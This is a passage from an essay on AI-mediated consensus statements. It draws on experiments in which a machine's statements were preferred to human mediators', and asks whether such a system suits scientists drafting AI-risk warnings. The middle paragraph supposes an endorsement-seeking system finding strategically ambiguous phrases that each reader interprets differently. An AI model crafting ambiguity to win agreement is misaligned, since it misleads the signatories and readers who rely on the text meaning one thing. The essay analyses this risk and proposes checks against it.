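The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and rated the machine's as clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after mediation. The researchers found similar results in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

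These effects are modest, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. Language models have improved a lot since 2024, so a current system could probably write better statements. The differences between these volunteers and scientists drafting a warning about AI matter more. The scientists put their names on the result, some have employers or governments to worry about, and their statement is supposed to be true as well as popular. Tessler and colleagues acknowledged that their system did not check facts.

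A system that searches for wording people will endorse could also become very good at finding strategically ambiguous phrases. "Independent audit", for example, would score well because people who disagree can each read it their own way. The clarity ratings are only a partial safeguard, because an ambiguous sentence can seem clear to each reader. Organisers could use a second model to test the draft by inventing ordinary cases that signatories might judge differently. They would also have to choose whose model to use, since a statement about the dangers of AI companies would look compromised if they had used one of those companies' products to draft it.

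The method leaves a written record of participants' criticisms and of the opinions they had to state before seeing a draft. Organisers of the main AI statements do not seem to have published anything comparable. If they kept these opinions and released them without names, readers could compare the final text with what the median participant wanted at the start, and measure how much was removed to reach agreement. In a group of 25 well-known scientists, however, colleagues might recognise one another's opinions, and people who expected that would write more cautiously from the beginning.
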